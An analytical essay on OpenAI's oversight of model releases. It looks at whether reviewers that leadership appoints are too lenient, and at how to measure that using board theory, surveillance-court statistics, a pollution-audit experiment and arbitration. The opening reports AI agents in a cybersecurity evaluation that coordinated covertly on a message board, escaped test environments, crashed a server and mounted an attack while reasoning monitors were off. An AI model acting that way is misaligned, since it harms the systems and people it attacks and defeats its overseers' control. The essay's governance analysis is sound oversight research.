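Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, traces what the company's staff knew and when. In May, some of them noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required." On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three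 days later. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee took part in the decision to continue testing. Even a candid management could not have passed on what its staff had not noticed or understood. But staff knew about some of the trouble weeks before the attack, and nobody outside the company can tell how far up the company that knowledge went.

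Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May that it had often asked for more information or data before its final review of a model. The trouble in the summer arose while OpenAI was still testing its models. A committee whose formal briefings cover major releases may have had no reason to ask about it.

Asking good questions also takes time, and the committee's members are part-time directors. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack, far more than a few directors could read. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit, to which the committee belongs, employed anyone to help it oversee the company. OpenAI may have assigned people without announcing it. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources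 it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract for this support is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Directors who are independent of the company can miss information. Of the nonprofit's 11 directors, only Kolter and Paul Christiano do not also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. They have fewer conflicting duties than their colleagues, but they do not automatically attend the company's board meetings. The agreements give Kolter, as the committee's chair, the right to observe those meetings. Whether Christiano has the same right is not public.

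### Why a chief executive may tell a friendly board more

In "A Theory of Friendly Boards" (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue that shareholders can be better off with a board that is less independent of the chief executive. Their argument starts from the board's two jobs, which are to advise the chief executive and to monitor and sometimes overrule them. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and the chief executive has much of the information it needs.

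The model runs as follows:

1. Shareholders decide how independent the board will be. The chief executive's preferred projects differ somewhat from the ones that would be best for shareholders.
2. The chief executive chooses whether to share private information with the board.
3. The board decides how closely to monitor. An informed board monitors more, because taking over a decision is worth more to a board that understands it. An independent board also monitors more than a friendly one, because it disagrees more with the chief executive.
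4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board makes the decision. Otherwise the chief executive makes it, with the help of the board's advice.

At the second step, the chief executive has to weigh better advice against a greater chance of losing control. Suppose good advice is worth 3 units to the chief executive and losing control costs 10. Sharing the information raises a friendly board's chance of taking over from 10% to 20%, which costs the chief executive 1 unit on average (0.1 × 10). The advice is worth more than that, so the chief executive shares. With an independent board, the chance rises from 10% to 50%. This costs 4 units, so the chief executive says nothing. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

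Shareholders who insist on a tough board may thus get one that management tells little. A friendlier board intervenes less often for a given amount of information, but it has more information and gives better advice. Adams and Ferreira show that shareholders can be better off with the friendlier board. Some research suggests that friendlier boards help companies innovate, which would fit the model's claim that they give better advice.

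The same trade-off can arise when reviewers judge AI models. Suppose 100 release requests each have a serious hidden flaw. Staff tell a friendly panel about all 100 flaws, and it stops 60 releases. An independent panel would stop 90% of the flawed releases it knew about, but staff tell it about only 50 of the flaws, so it stops 45. The friendly panel is safer in this case, and the independent panel would have to hear about two-thirds of the flaws to match it.

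But the friendly panel does better than the half-informed independent panel only if it acts on most of what it learns. If it stopped 40 of the releases rather than 60, the independent panel would do better. Staff may well be most open with a reviewer they expect to do nothing, and that kind of trust does not improve safety.

AI review also differs from the board model in what the chief executive gains by sharing information. In the model, the gain is useful advice from the board. The chief executive of a large AI developer can get technical advice from hundreds of employees without consulting anyone who might block a launch. The engineers who build a system's protections may have more reason to talk to reviewers, who can point out a weakness while there is still time to fix it. The argument for reviewers whom management trusts therefore seems stronger for a safety specialist who works with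 the engineers from the start than for a board that sees the system shortly before launch.

OpenAI's history roughly fits the model. The old board could dismiss Altman, and did in November 2023. Its former directors say he told them too little. But an executive who was merely disorganised, or who disliked any oversight, might have treated a friendlier board the same way. One company's experience can't show which explanation is right, especially when much of the evidence comes from people who had fallen out with Altman.

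### When a lenient reviewer's warning counts for more

Another argument for reviewers who share leadership's outlook is that leadership may be more likely to believe them. In "The Value of Biased Information" (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert considered a leader who leans towards one option and must choose an adviser. An adviser with the same leaning will usually recommend that option, which gives the leader little information. But if that adviser recommends against it, the evidence must have been strong enough to overcome the bias. A neutral adviser will object more often, but each objection is weaker evidence and may not change the leader's mind.

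The lenient reviewer and the strict, careful reviewer from the earlier example show how this works. As before, 20 of the 100 models they see are unsafe. The lenient reviewer refuses half of the unsafe models and 2.3% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model this reviewer refuses is unsafe is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.023) = 0.85.

The strict reviewer refuses 84.1% of the unsafe models and 15.9% of the safe ones, so the same calculation gives 0.57.

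| | Strict and careful reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Models refused (of 100) | 30 | 12 |
| Chance that a refused model is unsafe | 57% | 85% |
| Models approved (of 100) | 70 | 88 |
| Chance that an approved model is unsafe | 4.5% | 11% |

Now suppose the reviewer only advises, and the executive who decides will cancel a launch only if the model is at least 70% likely to be unsafe. A refusal from the strict reviewer is never strong enough evidence to meet that threshold, so the executive ignores it and releases all 20 unsafe models. Only the lenient reviewer is useful to this executive, because that reviewer's refusals do meet the threshold and lead the executive to cancel 12 launches, 10 of them of unsafe models.

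The result reverses if the person deciding is cautious. A board might allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 8%. A model approved by the lenient reviewer still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, so the board would refuse every model whatever this reviewer said. The strict reviewer's approval lowers the chance to 4.5%, so the board can release the 70 models that reviewer approves. Calvert's argument therefore favours an adviser who shares the inclinations of whoever makes the decision. At OpenAI, it supports having a Safety Advisory Group that thinks like leadership, but a cautious board would learn very little from that group's approvals.

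The case for a sympathetic reviewer is strongest when nobody can change who makes the launch decision. An executive who would launch a model with a 57% chance of being unsafe is a poor choice to make it. If the strict reviewer's refusals were binding, three unsafe models would be launched, compared with 10 when this executive listens to the lenient reviewer.

Calvert's reasoning also depends on the adviser speaking up. Suppose the lenient reviewer fears losing the job and keeps quiet about a random half of the models they would otherwise refuse. Each refusal they voice is as convincing as before, but the executive now stops five unsafe models instead of ten. A reviewer who shares leadership's views and is very persuasive can therefore still do little good because leadership controls their appointment.

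Murati testified at the trial that Altman had been deceptive at times, but also that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023. By the same logic, her criticism is stronger evidence than the same criticism from an ally of Musk would be, although she now runs a competing AI company.

### Access, staff and expertise without the tie

Both arguments for friendly reviewers are weaker when reviewers don't have to rely on goodwill for information. In the example with 100 flawed releases, an independent panel that could find every flaw for itself would stop 90 of them, compared with the friendly panel's 60. The strength of both arguments therefore depends largely on which information leadership can withhold.

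The results of scheduled tests are fairly hard to withhold from reviewers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, would notice if a Capabilities Report were missing. Early doubts, near misses and a partner's unreviewed test abroad are much easier to leave out, because reviewers don't know to expect them. If a rule gave reviewers only the final test report, they wouldn't learn about any of these.

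A stronger rule would let reviewers read test logs and incident records directly, and question staff without a manager present. It could also require staff to report certain events, such as an escape from a test environment, within a fixed number of hours. Leadership would then gain much less by keeping quiet, because reviewers could learn of the problem anyway. (Outside evaluators need similar access, and have more trouble getting it.)

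Even with full access to records, reviewers can see only what somebody wrote down. After Altman's reinstatement, an investigation into his conduct ended without a published report, and new directors were supposed to hear the findings in oral briefings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all of them had received the briefings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge denied that they had. A written report to each director would have prevented the dispute. But if access is mandatory, people who expect reviewers to read everything might write less down or discuss problems only in person.

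Access is of little use to directors who have no time to use it, so the committee would also need staff who can search the records and spot what is missing. If OpenAI met its duty to support the nonprofit by lending it company employees, those employees might expect to return to jobs under the managers they had been checking. People who depend on leadership would then be choosing what the committee's members read, even if the members themselves were no more dependent on leadership than before. The committee could avoid this problem by hiring its own staff and paying them from its own budget.

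A company can also get insiders' expertise without letting them approve releases. Adams and Ferreira compare single boards, which both advise and monitor, with two-tier systems like Germany's, which separate supervision from management. An AI developer could similarly have trusted insiders help engineers find and fix problems, while an independent body with its own access to the records decided whether to release. It is hard to decide what the insiders must pass on, because the independent body needs their knowledge, but engineers will come to treat them as monitors and stop confiding in them if they report every conversation. A reasonable compromise might keep early discussions private but require insiders to report test results, incidents and any concern that remains unresolved at launch.

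Former employees are another source of expertise. They know how the company works and no longer depend on it for their jobs, though some still own its shares. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Christiano left OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, so he too must rely on what its current staff show him.

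## How to measure the effect of appointment on approval

A difference in approval rates does not by itself show that appointment by leadership makes reviewers more lenient. Leadership's own panel could approve 90% of release requests and an independent panel 75% even if both applied identical standards.

### Three problems with approval rates

A panel appointed by leadership and an independent panel may see different requests. Suppose every reviewer approves 95% of routine updates and 50% of new frontier models. If leadership's panel gets 90 updates and 10 frontier models, it approves an average of 90.5% of requests. If the independent panel gets 50 of each, it approves 72.5%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases, and a company that calls in outsiders mainly for its most worrying models would show a similar gap. An analyst can adjust for this if the records show what kind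 of model each request concerned, but reviewers' decisions also depend on factors that aren't recorded.

Teams may also fix or drop weak requests before the reviewer formally sees them. This *pre-filtering* can give a strict reviewer a higher approval rate than a lenient one. Suppose teams want to release 100 models. If they know the reviewer is strict, they drop the 25 weakest, and the reviewer approves 73 of the other 75, or 97%. If they know the reviewer is lenient, they submit all 100, and the reviewer approves 90, or 90%. The strict reviewer approves 17 fewer models but appears more compliant.

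The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a well-documented example, decides whether the government may carry out wiretaps and searches to gather foreign intelligence. By 2013, press reports put its approval rate above 99%, and some critics called it a rubber stamp. Walton (2013), writing to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the court's presiding judge, described what happened before the court issued those approvals.

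The government normally has to send the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the judge on duty. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can amend the application, ask for a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it. The 99% figure covered only final applications, so it left out any that the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse.

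The court began counting its interventions in the summer of 2013. From July to September, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it, not counting corrected typing errors. These changes occurred even though the court seemed to approve everything.

This figure doesn't show that the court was strict. Walton warned that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in CIO, called the number "practically useless" without some idea of what the court was objecting to. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the contacts could also suggest closeness, since the court's staff met government lawyers as often as two or three times a week. Comparison with other courts doesn't help much either. Walton pointed out that judges approved wiretap applications in criminal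 cases at an even higher rate, refusing only five of 13,593 from 2008 to 2012.

Official statistics now count applications both ways. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight of the orders. The courts' administrators, who include drafts that the government abandoned, counted 257 applications for surveillance or searches. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, and refused 15 in part and three outright.

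These figures also illustrate the third problem with approval rates, which is that "approved" can cover very different decisions. The rate for 2025 is 99% if every application that the court did not refuse outright counts as approved, but 61% if only those it granted as proposed count. A record of final outcomes can also hide refusals that came before an approval. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification for counternarcotics surveillance, but it approved one in April, according to ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

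Reviewers' decisions about AI releases are just as easy to miscount. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks for better safeguards and the model is released with them three months later, a researcher could count the request as an approval. A cancelled launch might not be counted at all, because if staff withdrew a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before the group formally decided, a list of the group's decisions would contain no refusal.

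Counting refusals instead doesn't solve the problem. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that frequent stops can mean either that supervisors are vigilant or that the work reaching them is poor. They would rather count how many decisions changed after being challenged. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions.) Vladeck's objection applies to this measure too, so an analyst would need to see what changed as well as how often.

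### Drawing lots for the reviewer

The strongest design is for a company to assign each release request at random to one of two panels, one chosen by its leadership and the other by an outside body. Both panels would have the same powers and the same access to information. Over enough requests, they would get a similar mix of safe and unsafe models.

The draw has to happen when a team first proposes a release. The analyst must count every request under its assigned panel, even if the team later withdraws it. Otherwise teams that draw the tougher panel could drop their weak requests, and pre-filtering would spoil the comparison again. Leadership could also spoil it by exempting urgent launches or letting a team resubmit in the hope of drawing the other panel.

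Courts in Brazil show why outsiders should check the lottery. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) relied on São Paulo's small claims courts, where software assigns each lawsuit to a judge when it enters the system. The study tested whether the assignment was random by comparing how much politicians' ages varied from judge to judge with the variation in simulated random draws. The assignment passed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.072, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence against randomness. Brazil's Supreme Court does not disclose how its assignment algorithm accounts for the cases each justice has already received. *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (2018) found no large bias there, but in some types of case certain justices were more likely than others to receive the next one, even when all had previously received equal shares. An AI developer could avoid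 such doubts by publishing its assignment rule and letting someone outside the company run the draw.

Even a perfect lottery for requests would only show that one panel is more lenient than the other. If there is one panel of each kind, the reason may be the personalities of ten people, not who appointed them. A better study would have several panels of each kind and draw all the candidates from one pool of qualified people. It could also separate two of the ways in which appointment might matter:

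- On some panels, leadership picks the members and can reappoint them.
- On others, leadership picks the members for a single fixed term.
- On the rest, a lottery picks the members from the same pool, also for a single fixed term.

If panels with renewable terms approve releases more often than panels that leadership picks for a single term, the likely cause is that their members want to keep their seats. If leadership's single-term panels approve releases more often than panels chosen by lottery, the likely cause is whom leadership picks. This reasoning fails if leadership picks different sorts of people when it knows it can't reappoint them.

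Random assignment can also help show whether the extra approvals do harm. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain the method in *Leniency Designs* using patent examiners, some of whom grant more patents than others. Applicants are assigned to examiners at random, so comparing what later happens to lenient and strict examiners' applicants shows the effect of a patent in borderline cases.

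Suppose a panel appointed by leadership and an independent panel each handle 100 AI release requests. Leadership's panel approves 90, 12 of which lead to a serious incident. The independent panel approves 75, nine of which do. The 15 extra approvals produce three extra incidents, so about one in five of these borderline releases does harm.

This calculation assumes that panels affect incidents only by approving or refusing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that the assumption would fail for patents if examiners also gave firms advice. It would often fail for AI, because safety reviewers set conditions that make a model safer. A reviewer's leniency is better measured by their approval rate in other cases, because if the rate included the case under study, that case's outcome would partly determine the measure meant to explain it. If a reviewer has decided only five cases, each one moves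 their approval rate by 20 percentage points.

Differences in reviewers' skill also make the effect of appointment hard to measure. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who received patients more or less at random. Skill explained 39% of the variation in how often they diagnosed pneumonia. It explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the authors work. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia on weaker evidence because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. An AI reviewer who can't interpret the tests well might likewise refuse many models as a precaution, and so appear strict. Chan and colleagues warn that studies can be highly misleading if they attribute such differences to leniency alone.

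### A second, blind review

Few chief executives would agree to choose at random who rules on their biggest launches. A company could instead leave the decision with its own panel and ask an independent panel to review every request as well. The independent panel would get the same file at the same time and record its verdict without knowing the other panel's. Because both panels would judge the same models, differences between cases could not explain a gap in their approval rates.

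The company would have to show outsiders its confidential test results and keep each panel's verdict secret until both had finished. A leak would distort the comparison, since people who know another panel's answer tend to move towards it. If staff leave a warning sign out of the file, both panels will miss it and could agree where they would otherwise have differed. If staff then mention it only to leadership's panel, the verdicts could differ because the panels saw different evidence.

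The second panel would also know that its verdict can't delay a release. Its members might refuse more freely than if they had to face the engineers, or they might read less carefully. The company could reduce this problem by making the second verdict binding in, say, one request out of ten, chosen at random after both panels had voted. Both panels would then vote knowing that the second verdict might count, but the company would occasionally lose a launch that its leadership wanted.

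A blind review measures how often the two panels disagree, but it can't show which panel was right. If the independent panel refuses 15 models that leadership's panel approves, those models may have been dangerous or safe.

### Planting flawed cases

To find out who is right, researchers need cases whose correct answer they already know. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, used one to test the boards that approve medical research on people. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how its investigators invented a medical device and a company to go with it. They based their proposed trial of the device on one that had been rejected some years before, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*, and sent it to three real boards. Two rejected it, and one reviewer called it the "riskiest thing I've ever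 seen on this board", as ProPublica reported. The third board approved it unanimously.

Sending one flawed plan to three boards can expose a bad reviewer, but three decisions are too few to give a reliable approval rate. The test also included no sound proposal for comparison, so a board that refused everything would have passed. A better test would include both sound and flawed requests and measure the *scrutiny gap*, the approval rate for sound requests minus the approval rate for flawed ones.

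In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this measure on simulated company boards made up entirely of AI language models. They wrote business proposals in sound and flawed versions. Each flawed version was persuasive but contained one fatal error that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or sums that didn't add up. A separate model checked that the flaws were real. The researchers prompted each board to be trusting, sceptical or neutral towards AI, or left AI out of the prompt.

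Boards with different attitudes approved nearly all the sound proposals, but they differed greatly on the flawed ones. These results can be put into the model of threshold and discrimination from the earlier worked example. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

cutoff = z(approval rate for safe requests)

discrimination = z(approval rate for safe requests) − z(approval rate for unsafe requests).

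The lenient reviewer in that example approved 97.7% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. Since z(0.977) is 2 and z(0.5) is 0, the formulas give a cutoff of 2 and a discrimination of 2. The careless reviewer approved 84.1% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, which gives a cutoff of 1 and a discrimination of 1. These are the values the example started from.

| Simulated board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Scrutiny gap (points) | Cutoff | Discrimination |
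|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% | 11.0 | 1.96 | 0.86 |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 46.1 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% | 82.6 | 1.96 | 3.00 |

On these estimates, the trusting boards had the same cutoff as the sceptical ones but were much worse at telling good proposals from bad, which makes them more like the careless reviewer than the lenient one. The cutoffs are imprecise because approving 97.5% of roughly 77 sound proposals means refusing only about two. The neutral boards approved every sound proposal, so the formulas give no finite answer for them. The study varied the attitudes of AI models, not who appointed human reviewers, so it is useful here mainly to demonstrate the method.

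The scrutiny gap is a poor substitute for the two separate estimates. In the earlier example, the strict and lenient reviewers recognised danger equally well, but their gaps were 68 and 48 points because they used different cutoffs. A study should therefore publish the approval rates for sound and flawed cases separately.

An AI developer could not easily plant a whole fake model, because its reviewers know which models exist. It could instead alter part of a real file, for example by replacing one safeguard's test results with failing ones. Someone outside the product team would keep a record of which files were altered and reveal it before any decision took effect, so that no one released a model based on a false report. The test would be worthless if leadership knew which files were false and warned the panel it appointed.

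Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a check for this in software testing, where AI models write code and similar models inspect it. The check divides the rate at which an inspector misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 suggests that builder and inspector err independently. The same ratio could reveal blind spots that a release panel shares with the company's engineers. If the panel missed 20% of the flaws that outsiders planted but 50% of those that the engineers had overlooked, the ratio would be 2.5. The panel would then be much less independent than its results on planted flaws suggested, whoever had appointed it.

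### Changes of rule and later incidents

If a company decides for its own reasons to take the choice of reviewers away from its chief executive, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect by comparing approval rates before and after the change. They need good records from both periods and, if possible, a second company that kept its rules. Suppose the approval rate falls from 90% to 80% at the company that changed and from 88% to 83% at the other. The first company's rate would probably have fallen by five points anyway, so the estimated effect of the new rule is the remaining five points.

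The main danger is that companies seldom change their rules at random. They often change them after a scandal, when people are more cautious, and new models may be riskier than the previous year's. Altman's departure from OpenAI's board committee is a poor case for this design because the "before" period lasted less than four months. Where members change gradually, researchers can track the share who arrived under the current chief executive, as they do in studies of company boards.

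The weakest design compares incidents after approval. If models approved by leadership's panel cause more incidents than those approved by an independent panel, leadership's panel may be too lenient. The company must define an incident in advance, follow every model for the same length of time and record how many people use it, since a popular model has more chances to do harm. Even then, the panel with more incidents may have judged riskier models. Nobody can observe what a refused model would have done, so this method also can't detect a panel that refuses too many models. The worst harms are so rare that a reckless panel could go for years without one. Near misses and emergency changes to safeguards are more common, but the number found depends partly on how hard the company looks for them.

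### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose the true approval rates are 90% for leadership's panels and 75% for independent ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of decisions they need from each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.75)² ≈ 97.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 100 decisions per group, or 200 in all.

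David Robinson saw 12 frontier launches in three and a half years at OpenAI. At that pace, the company would take about 58 years to make 200 release decisions. If the two groups of reviewers had true approval rates of 90% and 85%, detecting the difference would require nearly 700 decisions per group. A difference in serious incidents would be even harder to detect, since distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 releases per group.

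The study would need more decisions than that, because decisions by the same panel are not independent. If each panel makes 20 decisions and 5% of the variation comes from differences between panels, the number of decisions needed nearly doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95). The study would then need about ten panels of each kind.

Better designs can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose two panels review the same requests blind, and in 17% of cases only leadership's panel approves, while in 2% only the independent panel does. The gap is still 15 points, but about 64 requests would be enough to detect it. A test with planted cases can be even smaller. The strict and lenient reviewers from the earlier example approve 16% and 50% of unsafe models, and 29 flawed files for each would be enough to detect the difference, even if both reviewers read the same 29.

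Pooling decisions across companies would also help. If the 12 developers whose frameworks METR compared all released frontier models at OpenAI's pace, they would make about 41 decisions a year and reach 200 in five years. But each company would have to use both panels it appointed and independent ones. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of appointment with every other difference between the companies. The companies would also need common definitions of a release, a condition and a refusal.

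A company could get more data from smaller decisions, such as whether to open a model to more users, connect it to a new tool or relax a safeguard. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a release may be the last of hundreds of choices, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. These decisions are common enough for random assignment to be practical, and leadership would lose little by using a lottery for them. But because leadership has little at stake in them, they may understate the effect of appointment. A reviewer who fears losing a seat has little reason to worry about refusing a minor request that the chief executive never hears of.

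Past release requests are the quickest source of evidence, because new panels could review them within months without delaying a launch. Researchers would first have to remove the models' names and any information about what happened after release, though specialists would still recognise a famous system. Reviewers' standards may also have changed since the original decisions, because abilities that seemed alarming three years ago are now ordinary.

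Rereading old files mostly removes reviewers' fear of displeasing leadership, because nothing depends on their answers. If reviewers appointed by leadership are still more lenient than others on these files, they probably hold more lenient views. If they privately refuse many models that they approved at the time, dependence on leadership more likely explains the original approvals, although the reviewers may only have learned from what happened later.

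### What a release log should record

All of these methods depend on records that outsiders can trust. The surveillance court offers a precedent, because the courts' administrators compile these counts rather than the government lawyers who make the applications. A 2015 law requires the administrators to publish the number of applications, approvals, modifications and refusals each year, as set out in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

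The definitions in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' report for 2024 would suit an AI developer. If the government drops a draft application after learning that the court would not grant it, the office counts a refusal. It counts a shortened authorisation or an added reporting duty as a modification, and it lists partial refusals in a separate column. It doesn't count a change when the government adds facts to an application at the court's request but leaves its proposed order the same. A release log should include such changes.

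A log for AI releases would need at least these fields:

- **The request:** the model, the kind of access that the team wants to give, the risks it raises, and the dates of the first draft and the formal submission.
- **The reviewers:** their names, who appointed and pays each of them, who can remove or reappoint them, when their terms end, and any shares they hold in the company.
- **Assignment:** how the request came to these reviewers, and any exemption from the usual rule.
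- **Evidence:** which reports, test logs and incident records the reviewers received, and when.
- **Changes before submission:** what the team altered after a reviewer's question or objection.
- **Requests withdrawn:** the date, the reason, and whether a reviewer had signalled a refusal.
- **First opinions:** each reviewer's view before the panel discussed the request.
- **The result:** approved as submitted, approved with changes, refused in part, delayed, refused, or withdrawn after an objection.
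- **Conditions set:** what the reviewers required, the deadline, and whether the company met it.
- **Dissent:** each objection and the answer to it, both in writing before the decision. An outside body could keep the dissenters' names confidential.
- **The final decision:** who made it, and whether that person overruled the reviewers.
- **What followed:** how many people used the model, any incidents and near misses, and, after a refusal, whether the team submitted the model again.

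## Experiments that varied whose side the reviewer was on

No AI developer has published a trial that randomly assigned reviewers to releases. Researchers in other fields have run trials of this kind with pollution auditors, arbitrators and forensic experts. More recently, they have tested AI models as reviewers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the state regulator an annual emissions audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, much as an AI company is to hire its own auditor under the White House accord. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the air and waste water, and files a report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

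The existing system had strict rules. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a typical factory in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

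The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new set of rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
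- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-tests. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-tested a sample of the factories that were under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

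The results for airborne particles from factory boilers show what was wrong with the old system. The table gives the share of readings just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, meaning between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Re-tests just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the re-tests did not. If factories had cut their emissions just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit close to what most factories already emitted, the re-tests would have bunched there too. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but 59% did in the re-tests. Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 factories when only 41 complied, so they passed at least 52 of the 59 that were over the limit, or 88%.

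The re-tests also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to report a figure slightly below the limit than to take proper samples and document a very low one. So the auditors were careless as well as lenient. They passed most of the factories that should have failed, and their reports were a poor guide to which factories were clean.

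Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It shut down or threatened to shut down fewer than 10% of factories that were slightly over a limit, but more than 70% of those at over ten times the limit. By the same logic, a more honest review of AI models would change what product teams submit only if a bad verdict had consequences for the teams.

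### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. The new rules also changed who paid the auditor, how much, and whether anyone checked the work. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues also doubted that any part would work by itself. An auditor who is paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and still invent figures. Re-tests would do little if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would continue to attract clients. And a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor.

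Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Honest firms volunteering for the new scheme therefore can't explain the result. Selection may still matter in ordinary practice, but the terms of the job were enough to change what a given auditor reported. The estimate was less certain (p = 0.12) when the researchers repeated this comparison using the gap between auditors' readings and re-tests.

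The bonus for accuracy probably helped too. Auditors' readings at the factories under the new rules had been falling, but they rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year. If the bonus caused the rise, auditors were still under-reporting during the first year, even though the factories no longer chose or paid them. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year may have caused the rise.

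There is also tentative evidence that checks work even when those being reviewed still appoint the reviewer. Under the old rules, factories chose and paid their own auditors. Audit firms reported more accurately on these factories when the colleges had recently re-tested one of the firm's clients. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that someone might check those reports too.

The experiment has other limits. Around 30% of the factories filed no audit report in a given year, though the share was similar in both groups and correcting for it statistically barely changed the results on false reporting. The experiment lasted two years, and with more time the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive". The regulator was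 convinced enough to require random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

For AI, the experiment is most relevant to test results, because a second team can repeat an evaluation of a model just as an engineer can take another air sample. Re-tests and bonuses for accuracy would do much less to keep reviewers honest when they judge whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, since nobody can re-test that judgement.

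### Arbitrators and the side that appointed them

Companies and governments often settle disputes through arbitrators, who act as private judges. Each side commonly appoints one member of a three-person panel. Puig and Strezhnev (2017) point out in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* that records of past cases are a poor guide to whether the appointment itself biases arbitrators, because the parties don't choose them at random. A company will look for someone whose views already favour its case.

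Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, distinguishes selection effects, where each side picks arbitrators who agree with it, from affiliation effects, where arbitrators lean towards the side that appointed them even while trying to be neutral. Hiding from arbitrators which side appointed them could prevent affiliation effects but not selection effects.

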